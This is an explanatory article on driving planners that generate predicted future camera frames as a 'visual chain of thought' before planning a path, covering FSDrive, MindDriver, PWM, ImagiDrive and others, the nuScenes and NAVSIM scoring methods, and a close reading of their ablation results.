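# Predicted future video frames as a visual chain of thought in driving planners

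## What does it mean for a driving model to think in pictures?

A planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. Since 2025, several research groups have built planners that take in camera images, generate a picture of the road as it may look a moment later, and then use both to choose a path. They call the generated picture a visual chain of thought, by analogy with the written reasoning steps that language models produce before an answer. "Thinking" is a metaphor for generating this picture before choosing the path.

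### From camera images to a path

Older self-driving systems split the work among separately built modules that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route around them. An end-to-end driving model is a single learned network that maps camera images directly to a planned path. Zeng, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *FutureSightDrive*, write the task as

W = M(I, opt(T_com, T_ego))

Here, I is the set of images from the cameras around the car, M is the network, and W is the trajectory, a short list of future positions called waypoints. Each waypoint is a pair of coordinates (x, y) on the ground. The optional inputs, inside "opt", are a navigation command such as "turn left" and the ego status, meaning the speed and acceleration of the car being controlled (the "ego" car). A conventional controller then converts the waypoints into steering and braking. On NAVSIM, a public test for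 planners, a model gets eight camera views with up to 1.5 seconds of history and must return eight waypoints covering the next 4 seconds, according to *DriveDPO* (2025).

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, does the same job but starts from a pretrained vision-language model, a large network that has already learned from internet data to relate pictures to text. The model in *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) is typical. It takes a driving instruction, front-camera images and the car's past actions as one long sequence, and continues the sequence with tokens that encode the next trajectory. Tokens are the units a language model reads and writes, usually words or fragments of words.

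### What text leaves out

A VLA is built on a language model, so it can also write text. In early driving versions of chain of thought, the model described the scene, named the important objects, inferred what they would do and then planned. For example, it might write, "A van has stopped on the right and a pedestrian may step out from behind it, so slow down." A person can read this reasoning and compare it with the traffic rules.

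Such a sentence fits a van ten metres ahead and a van forty metres ahead equally well, though the right trajectory differs between the two. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, that language can describe spatial relations but does not preserve distances, lane layout, which objects hide which, or how the scene changes over time. They also point out that similarity in meaning is the wrong measure of similarity for driving, because a trash bin and a stalled car are unrelated as words but the planner has to avoid both in the same way. Zeng and colleagues add that a model can lose detail each time it converts, first from pictures to words and then from words to coordinates. A predicted image stays in the format of the camera input and shows every visible object in its place.

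This argument has gaps. Some driving models write out the coordinates of bounding boxes as text, which restores the geometry of the objects they list. A camera image contains no distances in metres, so the network has to infer them. Tang and colleagues ran no experiments and don't claim that one form of reasoning beats another. They also warn that a realistic-looking future may not preserve the geometry or the behaviour of other road users that safe control requires. The argument is a good reason to try pictures, but whether they help has to be measured.

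### World models and inverse dynamics

Two ideas from robotics and control supply the mechanism. A world model predicts how a scene will change, sometimes given a proposed action. Hu (2022), in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, traces the term to the psychology of mental models: a person's internal representation of the surroundings, of how their parts interact, and of what the person's own actions will do to them. In symbols, a world model estimates

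p(s′ | s, a)

the probability of a next state s′ given the present state s and an action a. Some world models leave out a. A model of that sort has to guess the car's own movement too, since the next image from a forward camera depends on how the car moves.

Inverse dynamics estimates p(a | s, s′), the action a that leads from the present state s to a given future state s′. For example, if two photographs are taken through a windscreen half a second apart and the scene has shifted to the right in the second, the car has turned left, and the size of the shift indicates how sharply. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a robot controller that infers one action from each pair of adjacent frames, so H generated frames yield H − 1 actions.

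A planner with a visual chain of thought first generates a future image from the present one, then works out which trajectory would connect them. The second step is easier than planning from scratch, provided the image already shows the car where it should be.

### Two ways to generate an image

Language models write by choosing the next token from a fixed vocabulary, again and again. To make one draw, researchers add visual tokens to the vocabulary. A separate network, the tokenizer, divides an image into a grid of small patches and replaces each patch with the number of the closest entry in a learned codebook. In the driving world model that Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023) introduce in *GAIA-1*, each token stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, and 576 tokens make up a frame. The model predicts the tokens in order, each one conditional on all those before it:

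p(q₁, …, qₙ) = p(q₁) × p(q₂ | q₁) × … × p(qₙ | q₁, …, qₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the real frame. Once the model has generated the full grid of tokens, a decoder turns it back into pixels. This approach is attractive for a VLA because words, pictures and actions can share one sequence, so the trajectory tokens follow the picture tokens and use them as context. However, it delays the trajectory, since a frame of 576 tokens takes 576 predictions in a row before the first waypoint appears.

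Diffusion models build the whole image at once and refine it. During training, a program adds random noise of a known strength to a real image, or more often to a latent, a compressed vector version of the image. The network learns to identify the noise by minimising

‖ε − f(x_k, k, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that the program added, x_k is the noisy image, k is the noise level, f is the network and c is the context, such as past frames or a text command. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes a part, and repeats until a clean picture remains. Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving*, apply this to several future frames jointly, with past frames as context.

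Token prediction and diffusion can be combined. GAIA-1 predicts tokens at 6.25 frames per second and passes them to a diffusion decoder, which renders smooth video at 25 frames per second. Hu and colleagues needed the decoder because frames decoded one at a time were not consistent with one another. The choice between the two methods often depends on the underlying vision-language model. Li and colleagues built one version of their model on a network that already represents images as discrete tokens, so they used next-token prediction. Their other version used a network that represents images as continuous features and has no visual vocabulary, so they attached a diffusion model to it.

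### Where the idea came from

Researchers spoke of "imagination" in driving models before those models planned with pictures. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022), from the British company Wayve and the University of Cambridge, presented MILE, a world model and driving policy that are trained together on recordings of expert driving. MILE compresses the camera view into a latent state of 512 numbers and predicts how that state will evolve. In the driving simulator CARLA, the researchers cut off the camera images for stretches of a drive, and the model kept driving from its own predicted states, including through a roundabout. A decoder could turn the latent states into a map of the scene from above, but the driving policy used the latent states directly.

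The idea of planning from generated video came from robotics. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi. Given one camera image and a written instruction, its diffusion model generates a video of the robot carrying out the task, and a small inverse dynamics model converts the video into motor commands. In a simulated block-arranging task with combinations of instructions absent from training, UniPi succeeded 60% of the time at placing blocks and 46% at arranging them relative to one another, compared with 13% and 10% for the best of the four baselines. To save computation, each sequence of commands ran to the end without adjusting to new observations. Du, Yang and colleagues also claimed that people can easily interpret a video plan, and so can check it and diagnose its faults, a claim that recurs throughout the later driving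 work.

Driving models meanwhile learned to produce convincing video. Wayve trained GAIA-1 on 4,700 hours of driving in London, and users could control the generated video with text or by choosing the car's speed and the curvature of its path. Wayve presented the model as a source of synthetic training data and a basis for prediction, but GAIA-1 did not choose the car's path. Yang and colleagues trained their 2024 model, GenAD, on more than 2,000 hours of more varied footage, mostly YouTube videos from at least 40 countries. They also added a lightweight planner that took the model's internal features as input rather than the finished frames.

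The name comes from "visual chain-of-thought reasoning", which Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed for VLAs in *CoT-VLA*, a paper on a robot model. The model generates a subgoal image showing how the scene should look some frames ahead, then a short sequence of actions to reach it. It then takes a new camera image and repeats the process. Learning to generate subgoal images doesn't require recorded actions, so ordinary video of people handling objects could serve as training data. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, the model averaged 81.1% success against 76.5% for the strongest earlier VLA, and the researchers report a 17% advantage on real robots. These gains can't be credited to the subgoal images alone, because CoT-VLA also predicts actions in groups and processes them differently, and Fu and colleagues found that both changes help. Within months, Zeng and colleagues had applied the approach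 to driving.

### Three uses of a predicted future

Many driving models now predict the future without planning from a picture of it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) places them on a spectrum from models that explicitly generate future scenes, such as GAIA-1, to models whose predictions remain implicit. For a planner, the timing of the prediction relative to the choice of path matters most.

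In a visual chain of thought, the model generates a future video frame before it generates a trajectory. It does this every time it plans while driving, and the trajectory can depend on what the frame contains.

Other planners first propose a set of candidate paths, then predict what would follow from each and pick the one with the best predicted outcome. Drive-WM did this with generated video. The more recent *CodeWAM* (2026) splits the prediction between a short program, which computes how the car itself would move along each candidate path, and a learned visual model, which estimates the consequences in the scene.

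A third group predicts frames only during training. A VLA has billions of parameters but learns from only a handful of waypoints per example, a problem Li and colleagues call a "supervision deficit". A future image adds thousands of training targets and needs no labelling. While driving, the model skips image generation to save time. An engineer can still have it generate an image, but the planned path does not depend on it.

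People who write about these systems often treat the three as the same, but a benefit shown for one may not apply to another. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether, and how much, photorealistic generation improves planning, as opposed to supplying extra training data.

### How the tests score a plan

Most of the results in this field come from two benchmarks. One of them, nuScenes, is a set of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, with six cameras covering the full circle around the car. Researchers compare the planned waypoints with the positions the human driver reached, usually over 3 seconds. The L2 error is the average distance between the two in metres. The collision rate is the percentage of plans in which the car's outline would overlap another object.

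L2 error is calculated in two ways, named after the earlier planners UniAD and ST-P3. The UniAD method averages the errors at exactly 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The ST-P3 method first averages the errors at all waypoints up to each of those times, then averages the three results. If a plan drifts steadily away from the human path by 0.25 metres every half second, its errors at 1, 2 and 3 seconds are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres, so the UniAD method gives 1.0. For the same plan, the ST-P3 method averages 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 to give 0.625. Zeng and colleagues report both, and one version of their model scores 0.96 metres by the UniAD method and 0.53 by the ST-P3 method.

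L2 also penalises any departure from the recorded drive, including a safe one. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) designed *NAVSIM* to judge what a plan would lead to. The planner receives one real moment and commits to a 4-second trajectory. A simulator moves the car along it while all other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does; this is what "non-reactive" means. The simulator then computes the PDM Score, or PDMS, named after the rule-based Predictive Driver Model:

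PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

- NC, no at-fault collision, is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0 if it hits a road user through its own fault, and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC, drivable area compliance, is 1 if the whole car stays on the drivable surface and 0 otherwise.
- EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route as a fraction of what a rule-based planner estimates the car could safely cover.
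- TTC, time to collision, is 1 unless at some moment the car, continuing at its current speed and heading, would hit something within a set time. Then it is 0.
- C, comfort, is 1 if acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) stay within limits.

Suppose a car drives safely and smoothly but a little too cautiously, so that NC, DAC, TTC and C are all 1 and EP is 0.8. Its score is (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.917. If the same car clips the kerb and leaves the drivable area, DAC becomes 0 and the whole score is 0, however good the rest of the plan is. If it stays on the road but follows another car too closely and fails the TTC test, the score is 0.5.

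Papers report the average of this result over about 12,000 test scenes, multiplied by 100. Because each scene is scored before averaging, putting the published average subscores into the formula may not give the published total, as *PlanWAM* (2026) notes. For example, the average subscores of a car that only holds its speed and heading give 17.9, while its actual PDMS is 20.6.

That constant-velocity car is at the bottom of the scale because Dauner and colleagues deliberately removed the scenes it could handle. A small network that receives only the car's own motion and the navigation goal, with no camera, scores 65.6. The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8, losing points almost entirely on progress, and *CodeWAM* reached 93.6 in November 2026. Scores at the top are therefore close together, and retraining one planner three times from different random starting points changed its score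 by about a point. To validate PDMS, Dauner and colleagues ran 151 planners in a longer simulation where each could keep replanning. PDMS correlated with the results better than a score based on distance from the human path.

NAVSIM v2 extends the formula to EPDMS. It adds multipliers for driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights alongside NC and DAC, and it adds terms for lane keeping and consistency between successive plans to the average inside the brackets. It also does not penalize a failure where the human driver failed the same test. EPDMS scores from different test sets cannot be compared. *CodeWAM* scores 92.1 on the ordinary test scenes and 50.6 on a harder two-stage set, where the planner must also continue from positions the human driver never reached.

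## How does a model draw the future and then plan from it?

FSDrive, short for FutureSightDrive, is a good example because a single network takes in the camera image, draws the future view and plans the trajectory. Zeng and colleagues, from Xi'an Jiaotong University and Alibaba's mapping company Amap, presented it in 2025. They started from Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters that can answer questions about pictures but cannot generate them. They trained it to generate an upcoming view from the front camera, with lane lines and object outlines drawn in, and then the waypoints of the trajectory.

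### Adding visual tokens to the vocabulary

Qwen2-VL cannot generate images because its vocabulary has no visual tokens. Zeng and colleagues added the codebook of MoVQGAN, an existing image tokenizer, to that vocabulary. Each visual token gets its own vector, as a word does, and the model learns during training which visual tokens tend to occur together.

The number of tokens in a frame depends on how much the tokenizer shrinks the image. A public implementation, *SBER-MoVQGAN*, comes in three sizes, all with a downsampling factor of 8, so one token covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels. FSDrive's frames are 128 pixels high and 192 wide, which gives

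(128 / 8) × (192 / 8) = 16 × 24 = 384 tokens

The predicted frame consists of 384 tokens from a codebook of 16,384 (2¹⁴) entries. Each token therefore carries at most 14 bits, and the whole frame at most 672 bytes, compared with 73,728 bytes as uncompressed pixels. Zeng and colleagues chose the low resolution for speed, since the model has to generate all 384 tokens before it can produce the trajectory.

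FSDrive generates future frames as discrete tokens from a fixed list, but it takes in the car's camera images as continuous vectors. Qwen2-VL's existing image encoder produces these vectors, and Zeng and colleagues left it unchanged. They suspect that discrete tokens are a poor format for understanding a scene, and offer this as a reason why Doe-1, an earlier model that also generates images, plans less accurately.

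### Learning to predict the next frame

A model learns to predict future frames by comparing its predictions with the frames the camera recorded shortly afterwards, so the footage needs no human labels. The nuScenes dataset has 28,130 labelled training samples and another 193,082 without labels, and both kinds are equally useful for this purpose.

About 200,000 images were enough to teach FSDrive to draw, while earlier projects that gave language models this ability used around 100 million. Zeng and colleagues take the difference as a sign that a vision-language model needs little data to unlock its ability to generate images. The task is also much narrower than general image generation, since FSDrive draws only road scenes from one dataset and each new frame closely resembles the one before it.

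A model trained only to draw future frames may lose some of its ability to interpret scenes. To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues mixed frame prediction with visual question answering, in which the model answers written questions about driving images. In this first stage, called pretraining, they updated all the language model's parameters, froze the encoders, and ran 32 passes through the data.

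The second stage, fine-tuning, took 12 passes through the training data on eight graphics cards. It trained the model on both trajectory planning and questions from DriveLM, a test of scene understanding. The same network does both tasks, and the prompt determines which one it performs. FSDrive scored 0.57 overall on DriveLM, against 0.56 for the best earlier system in the comparison, so learning to draw did not weaken its understanding of scenes.

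### Lane lines, then boxes, then the full frame

A camera image is mostly texture, such as tarmac, foliage and sky, so a model can get nearly all of it right and still put a cyclist in the wrong place. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained the model on geometry first, which they call progressive generation.

The model first draws the future lane dividers, which show where the car may drive. It then draws 3D bounding boxes around vehicles and other objects to show each one's position, size and heading. Both drawings are images, so they use the same visual tokens as a photograph. Finally, the model generates the complete frame with the two drawings as context, adding the scene's appearance to the layout. The lane and box drawings depend on the human annotations in nuScenes, so this part of the training cannot use the unlabelled footage.

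The model is trained only to reproduce the recorded tokens, and no separate check stops it from drawing two boxes that overlap. Zeng and colleagues therefore overstate what training does when they say the drawings enforce physical laws. The drawings do make layout errors count for more in training, because a lane divider that may occupy a few faint pixels in an ordinary frame is the main content of a drawing of lane dividers. The progressive order also made the generated frames more realistic, lowering FID from 12.7 to 10.1.

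### One frame, then the path

When FSDrive plans a path, it generates one future frame with the lane dividers and 3D boxes drawn into the scene, so each box already surrounds its car. Three separate pictures of the same size would take 1,152 tokens, three times as many, and the model would have to match each box in one picture with the corresponding car in another. Zeng and colleagues also wanted to avoid mixing pictures and words. If the model draws the road but describes the pedestrians in words, it has to relate the words to places in the picture before it can use them.

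Planning then takes two steps. Let I be the present camera images, Q the 384 tokens of the imagined frame and W the waypoints. The navigation command and, in some versions, the ego status are also part of the context, but the formulas below omit them. First the model generates the frame from the present:

P(Q | I) = P(q₁ | I) × P(q₂ | I, q₁) × … × P(q₃₈₄ | I, q₁, …, q₃₈₃)

Then it generates the waypoints from the present and the frame:

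P(W | I, Q) = P(w₁ | I, Q) × P(w₂ | I, Q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | I, Q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The network acts as a world model in the first step and performs inverse dynamics in the second. Without a visual chain of thought, the same network would compute P(W | I) directly.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the intended benefit with a diagram of a pedestrian near the road. A model that reasons in text describes a pedestrian on the right and no vehicle ahead, then drives straight and causes a collision. A model with the merged frame stays stopped because the frame shows where the pedestrian is about to be. The diagram is not an experiment, but it shows that the frame is meant to add the position of a moving object at a later time.

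The model computes the predicted frame from camera images it already has and what it learned in training, so the frame contains no new observations. In principle, the model could plan equally well without drawing anything if it worked out the pedestrian's next position internally. Any benefit from drawing must come from having the prediction in a form that is easier to use, or from the extra computation that 384 more tokens allow.

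In next-token training, the model predicts each token from the correct sequence up to that point, so it predicts the waypoints from the tokens of the real future frame. The camera recorded that frame as the human driver followed the path that the model has to predict. On the road, the model has only the future frame it generated. If that frame is wrong, the planning step has to work from a kind of error that was rare in training.

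The frame also shows only part of what the planner needs to know. To save time, FSDrive generates only the front view, so a car overtaking from behind appears in the camera input but not in the prediction. *DeepSight* (2026) criticises earlier models, including FSDrive, for predicting a single frame only a short time ahead, often half a second. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 5 metres in half a second but 30 metres over a three-second plan, so the planner has to extrapolate the remaining 25. The DeepSight model instead predicts five overhead maps of the scene at once, covering two seconds in half-second steps. Unlike FSDrive's frame, however, these maps are latents, which a person cannot look at.

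### What pretraining and the chain each contribute

Zeng and colleagues ran two sets of ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure what it contributes. Both sets used nuScenes, the Qwen2-VL-2B version without ego status, and the UniAD method of calculating errors. One set varies the pretraining, and the other varies what the fully pretrained model generates before the waypoints. The last column below converts each collision rate into a number of cases out of the 6,019 validation samples.

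| Version | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Samples with a collision (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, no chain | 1.22 | 0.67 | 40 |
| Pretraining on question answering only | 1.19 | 0.65 | 39 |
| Pretraining on 3D boxes only | 1.17 | 0.61 | 37 |
| Pretraining on lane dividers only | 1.06 | 0.65 | 39 |
| Pretraining on future frames only | 1.02 | 0.60 | 36 |
| Full pretraining, no chain | 0.98 | 0.58 | 35 |
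| Full pretraining, text chain | 0.97 | 0.53 | 32 |
| Full pretraining, mixed image and text chain | 0.98 | 0.50 | 30 |
| Full pretraining, visual chain | 0.96 | 0.40 | 24 |

Pretraining and the visual chain together reduce the L2 error by 0.26 metres. Pretraining accounts for 0.24 metres of that, and this part of the gain doesn't require the model to generate any frames while it plans. Most of it comes from learning to predict future frames, which alone lowers the error to 1.02 metres, while question answering contributes almost nothing. The network evidently learns something about motion and road layout from predicting frames that it can use directly in planning.

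The collision rate, by contrast, falls mostly because of the visual chain, which accounts for 0.18 of the 0.27 percentage-point drop. Pretraining accounts for the other 0.09. Adding the chain to the pretrained model reduces the collision rate by 31% but the L2 error by only 2%.

These two results are compatible, because an imagined frame that matters only in rare, dangerous situations could produce both. L2 is an average over every sample, and in most samples the car is following its lane. If the chain moved the path by half a metre in 1% of samples, the average L2 error would change by at most 0.005 metres, too little to show in the table. But if the car was about to hit something in those samples, the collision rate would drop sharply.

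The text of the paper does not always match its tables. According to the text, future-frame pretraining reduces collisions by 15.8%, but in the table the collision rate falls from 0.67% to 0.60%, a reduction of 10.4%. The text also says that box pretraining improves L2 and lane-divider pretraining improves collisions, but the table shows the larger gains the other way round. Box pretraining lowers collisions by 9% and L2 by 4%, while lane-divider pretraining lowers L2 by 13% and collisions by 3%. The table's results also make more sense, because lane dividers show the path a driver is likely to follow and boxes show what the car might hit.

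### Is it the picture that helps?

The visual chain's collision rate is 0.13 percentage points lower than the text chain's, but the two chains differ in content as well as format. According to Zeng and colleagues, the text describes only what the model currently perceives, while the frame shows a later moment. A text chain that listed where each car and pedestrian would be in half a second would make a fairer comparison, but the ablations do not include one.

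The mixed chain also includes a future frame, but it describes the perception results in words, while the merged frame draws them on the image as boxes and lane dividers. The mixed chain's collision rate is 0.50%, against 0.40% for the merged frame. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the clash between text and image formats in the mixed chain.

Another explanation is that most of the improvement comes from the boxes and lane dividers. They mark the objects that the car must avoid and the limits of its lane, much as separate modules did in older self-driving systems. A test of this would compare the merged frame with a plain future frame, and with boxes and lane dividers on an empty background. The published comparison of chains includes neither, so it supports using a future frame with annotations but provides little evidence about the effect of a realistic picture of the road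 alone.

### How few cases the result rests on

The pretrained model averages about 35 colliding samples without a chain and about 24 with the visual chain. The visual chain averages about 8 fewer than the text chain and about 6 fewer than the mixed chain. The rates in the table are averages over three points in time, and most collisions occur late in the plan. At 3 seconds, the visual chain lowers the collision rate from 1.33% to 1.02%, or from about 80 samples to 61. At 2 seconds, the count falls from 22 to 7, and at 1 second, from 5 to 4.

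If the predicted frame shows a moment much earlier than 2 seconds ahead, the improvement at 2 and 3 seconds would mean that predicting the near future helps the model choose a path that stays safe for longer. But chance could explain part of the result. If the collision counts of 35 and 24 were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 8, so a gap of 11 would be unremarkable. Both versions face the same scenes, which makes the comparison more reliable than that calculation suggests. However, nuScenes samples are half a second apart and come in runs of about 40 from the same drive, so a single awkward junction can produce several of the collisions. Zeng and colleagues report one result per version in their ablation tables, without showing how much it would vary between training runs.

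A rerun of FSDrive shows how large such variation can be. While testing their own model in *MindDriver*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained FSDrive with its official code on a newer and larger base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and gave it the ego status. It reached an L2 error of 0.67 metres and a collision rate of 0.32%, compared with the published 0.45 metres and 0.16% for the original version with ego status. The rerun came from a team with ties to FSDrive, since Zeng is a co-author of *MindDriver* and both projects involve Amap. Changing the base model shifted the collision rate by 0.16 percentage points, nearly as much as the 0.18 points that the visual chain contributes in the ablation, and shifted the L2 error by eleven times as much as the chain does.

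Ego status, which includes the car's own speed and acceleration, also has a large effect. When the model receives it, L2 error falls from 0.96 to 0.45 metres and the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.16%. Speed is a strong clue to where a car will be in three seconds, so a planner can score well on nuScenes while using little information about the road. This is why Zeng and colleagues put more weight on the results without ego status, which better test what the model gets from images. But a real car always has its own speed available, and the ablations don't show whether the imagined frame still prevents collisions when the model has that information.

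A later version of the work adds a comparison on NAVSIM among planners that use only images as input. Zeng and colleagues report that FSDrive also improves trajectories and reduces collisions there. But comparing complete systems cannot separate the effect of the predicted frame from the effects of the pretraining, the base model and any other differences between the systems.

### Telling the model what to draw

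FSDrive's training gives each of the frame's 384 tokens the same weight, so a patch of sky counts as much as the patch containing a child at the kerb. Zhang and colleagues object that this kind of image reasoning is not guided by the planning task, so the model does not learn which objects deserve attention. They add that it makes little use of the language model's existing knowledge of driving.

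Their model, MindDriver, keeps FSDrive's way of generating images but puts a text step before it. The model first writes an analysis of the scene, the risks and the appropriate action, then draws the future frame, then plans the path. With T for the text, the sequence is

P(T | I) × P(Q | I, T) × P(W | I, T, Q)

The text can direct the drawing towards, say, a van about to pull out. It also means the model has chosen an action, such as slowing down, before it draws the future.

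To create training examples, Zhang and colleagues had a larger vision-language model write an analysis of each recorded scene. A program checked the analysis's format and compared its decision with what the human driver did, and a second language model checked its logic. When an analysis failed, the first model tried again with the error as feedback. Zhang and colleagues then joined each approved analysis to the real future frame and trajectory.

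They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers for the same scene and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. In the first phase, the score measures how similar the imagined frame is to the real one using CLIP, a network that compares the general content of images. In the second, it measures how close the planned path is to the human driver's. Zhang and colleagues chose CLIP to keep traffic lights and pedestrians in the imagined frames, and it is less sensitive to texture than a comparison of individual tokens. But because CLIP compares overall content, the score may barely drop when a frame places a pedestrian a metre too far to the left.

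On the same base model and with ego status, MindDriver has an L2 error of 0.65 metres, compared with 0.67 for the rerun of FSDrive. Its collision rate is 0.20% compared with 0.32%, or about 12 samples with collisions instead of 19. As in FSDrive's own ablation, the L2 error changes little and the collision rate changes more, though the number of collisions is small. MindDriver differs from FSDrive in its text step, training data and reinforcement learning, so this comparison alone cannot show that better guidance for the drawing caused the improvement.

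## Is the frame a forecast or the result of a plan?

FSDrive generates the future frame before it chooses a path, so the frame is a forecast of what usually happens next on such a road and already contains a guess about how the car will move. Other planners choose a provisional path first and then generate a frame meant to show what would happen if the car took that path. The two kinds of frame may look identical.

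### The frame comes first

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *From Forecasting to Planning*, built a planner called Policy World Model, or PWM, that works in FSDrive's order but generates a short video. They call the video "action-free" because the model has no planned action as input when it generates the frames. This lets them pretrain PWM on 1,747 hours of YouTube driving footage that has no record of steering or speed. They then fine-tune it on sequences in this order:

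past frames → command and ego status → text description → future frames → waypoints

On NAVSIM, PWM takes two seconds of front-camera video, writes a description of the scene and generates ten future frames. A small output network then produces eight waypoints, using the description and the frames as context. The ten frames cover one second and the waypoints cover four, so the planner has to extrapolate the last three seconds.

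Ten frames would take 3,840 tokens at FSDrive's 384 tokens each. PWM uses 28 tokens per frame, or 280 in all, and generates all 28 tokens of a frame at once. Its tokenizer can compress this far because it encodes one earlier frame in detail, with 448 tokens, and uses it as a reference for the others. Zhao and colleagues found that up to half the tokens stay the same from one frame to the next, so a model can look accurate by copying the previous frame. In training, they therefore give more weight to the tokens that change.

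The command and the ego status shape the forecast. With "turn left" in its context, PWM should generate frames that show a left turn. But the command doesn't determine when to brake or how much room to leave a cyclist, and on those points the frames can only reflect what drivers in the training data tended to do.

*DriveWAM* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same order but starts from a pretrained video diffusion model. It calls the result a world-action model, meaning one trained to predict both future video and actions. The model generates latents for the next stretch of video, then generates the car's movement from them by inverse dynamics, without needing to turn them into viewable frames. The same network does both steps, whereas GenAD used a separate network to plan.

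Yielding and driving on both make plausible videos, so nothing in particular leads a video model to generate one rather than the other. Shi and colleagues therefore have a separate vision-language model write a short instruction, such as to yield or merge, before each stretch of video. In MindDriver, too, a decision in words comes before the image. The video is still a forecast of what drivers do, given that they intend to yield or merge as instructed.

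### A first plan, its picture, and a second plan

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ImagiDrive*, use two separate networks. The driving agent is a vision-language model that proposes trajectories. The scene imaginer is an existing driving world model that generates video for a given trajectory. They work in a loop:

1. The agent proposes a trajectory from the current front-camera image, the car's speed and a text prompt.
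2. The imaginer takes that trajectory, the current image and three images from the preceding quarter of a second, and generates a short video of the drive.
3. The agent receives the current image again, together with the imagined frames for 0.5 and 1.0 seconds ahead, and proposes a new trajectory.
4. The imaginer generates a video for the new trajectory, and the loop continues.

The loop ends when the trajectory has almost stopped changing, or after five rounds. To measure the change, ImagiDrive compares each new trajectory with the earlier ones:

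change = average over waypoints of ‖new − old‖ / ‖old‖

Each waypoint's change is the distance it has moved divided by its old distance from the car. A waypoint 20 metres away that moves by 0.6 metres contributes 0.03. The loop stops when the average falls below 0.05, which took 2.3 rounds on average in a test on turning scenes. ImagiDrive then selects the stored trajectory whose direction is closest to the average direction of all the stored trajectories.

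The stopping rule and the selection rule both measure agreement among the trajectories. Neither checks the imagined frames for a collision, so any correction has to come from how the agent responds to the frames. Its training may not prepare it well for this. Li and colleagues add blur, shadows and noise to the future frames in training to imitate the imaginer's defects, which suggests that they train on recorded frames. As in FSDrive's training, a recorded frame shows the view along the path that the model has to predict, so the agent can do well by inferring the path from the frame. If the agent is then shown a frame imagined from its own poor plan, it might propose that plan again, and the loop would stop because the trajectories agreed. ImagiDrive plans better on average with the loop than without it, but that doesn't show how often the agent rejects a bad first plan.

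VLA-World goes through the sequence once, in a single network built on the same base model as FSDrive. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, train it to list nearby road users, estimate the distance to the road edges, and predict the car's position and direction half a second ahead. It then generates the view at that moment. Since they pretrain it on all six cameras, it can generate a side view when the car is turning. It assesses the risks in the generated frame in text, then outputs a manoeuvre and a three-second trajectory.

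Wang and colleagues compare this to a driver who sees a pedestrian step into the lane, imagines what would happen at the present speed, and overrides the impulse to carry on. One reward in the reinforcement learning stage works against such an override, because it favours agreement between the half-second prediction and the final trajectory. At 10 metres per second, that discourages the model from changing the first 5 metres of its planned path, although it can still change the rest. Other rewards compare the manoeuvre and the trajectory with the human driver's, but none of them measures whether the imagined outcome was dangerous.

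In *UniDrive-WM*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2026) also generate the view that follows from a plan, but without a second planning step. They put the planning token directly before the image tokens, so the model settles the trajectory before it generates any of the image. They write that the frames refine the trajectory, but the refinement they describe happens in training, where learning to predict the frame also improves the planning network. During driving, the frame comes too late to affect the path it depicts, so it is not a visual chain of thought in the sense used here.

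Xiong and colleagues also tried the reverse order, generating the frame before the trajectory. This raised the average L2 error from 0.64 to 0.67 metres and the collision rate from 0.43% to 0.45%, but these differences are small and the comparison has only one result per version. Image quality worsened more, with FID rising from 7.2 to 9.1, plausibly because a model without the trajectory also has to predict how the camera will move.

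### Frames and actions in turn

A model can also plan a little, draw a little and continue. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-World VLA*, argue that a long video generated before planning is a "frozen hallucination". If the planner decides to brake slightly at 0.5 seconds, a frame for the third second that the model drew before this decision is out of date. They start from PWM's trained weights and make the model alternate between frames (F) and positions of the car (A):

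F(0.5 s) → A(0.5 s) → F(1.0 s) → A(1.0 s) → … → F(4.0 s) → A(4.0 s)

The frame for 1.0 seconds now depends on the position the model planned for 0.5 seconds. But within each half-second step, the model still generates the frame before the position. Liu and colleagues call this a closed loop, but the car hasn't moved yet, so all the feedback comes from generated frames, and a cyclist missing from the first frame may be missing from all eight. Their objection also applies less to PWM, which generates only one second of video, than to a model that generates all four seconds.

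The order within each step is the other way round in DrivingGPT, by Chen, Wang and Zhang, in *DrivingGPT*. They treat a drive as a text in which image tokens and action tokens alternate. An image takes 576 or 2,304 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, and an action takes three: one for movement forwards, one for movement sideways and one for rotation. The network learns two predictions:

p(image at t | earlier images, earlier actions)

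p(action at t | images up to t, earlier actions)

The action at time t is the car's movement from t to the next frame, so each new image comes after the movement that leads to it. The model chains these small movements to get the trajectory. Chen and colleagues left whole trajectories out of the sequence because each one would contain most of the next, and the model could copy the overlap without using the images.

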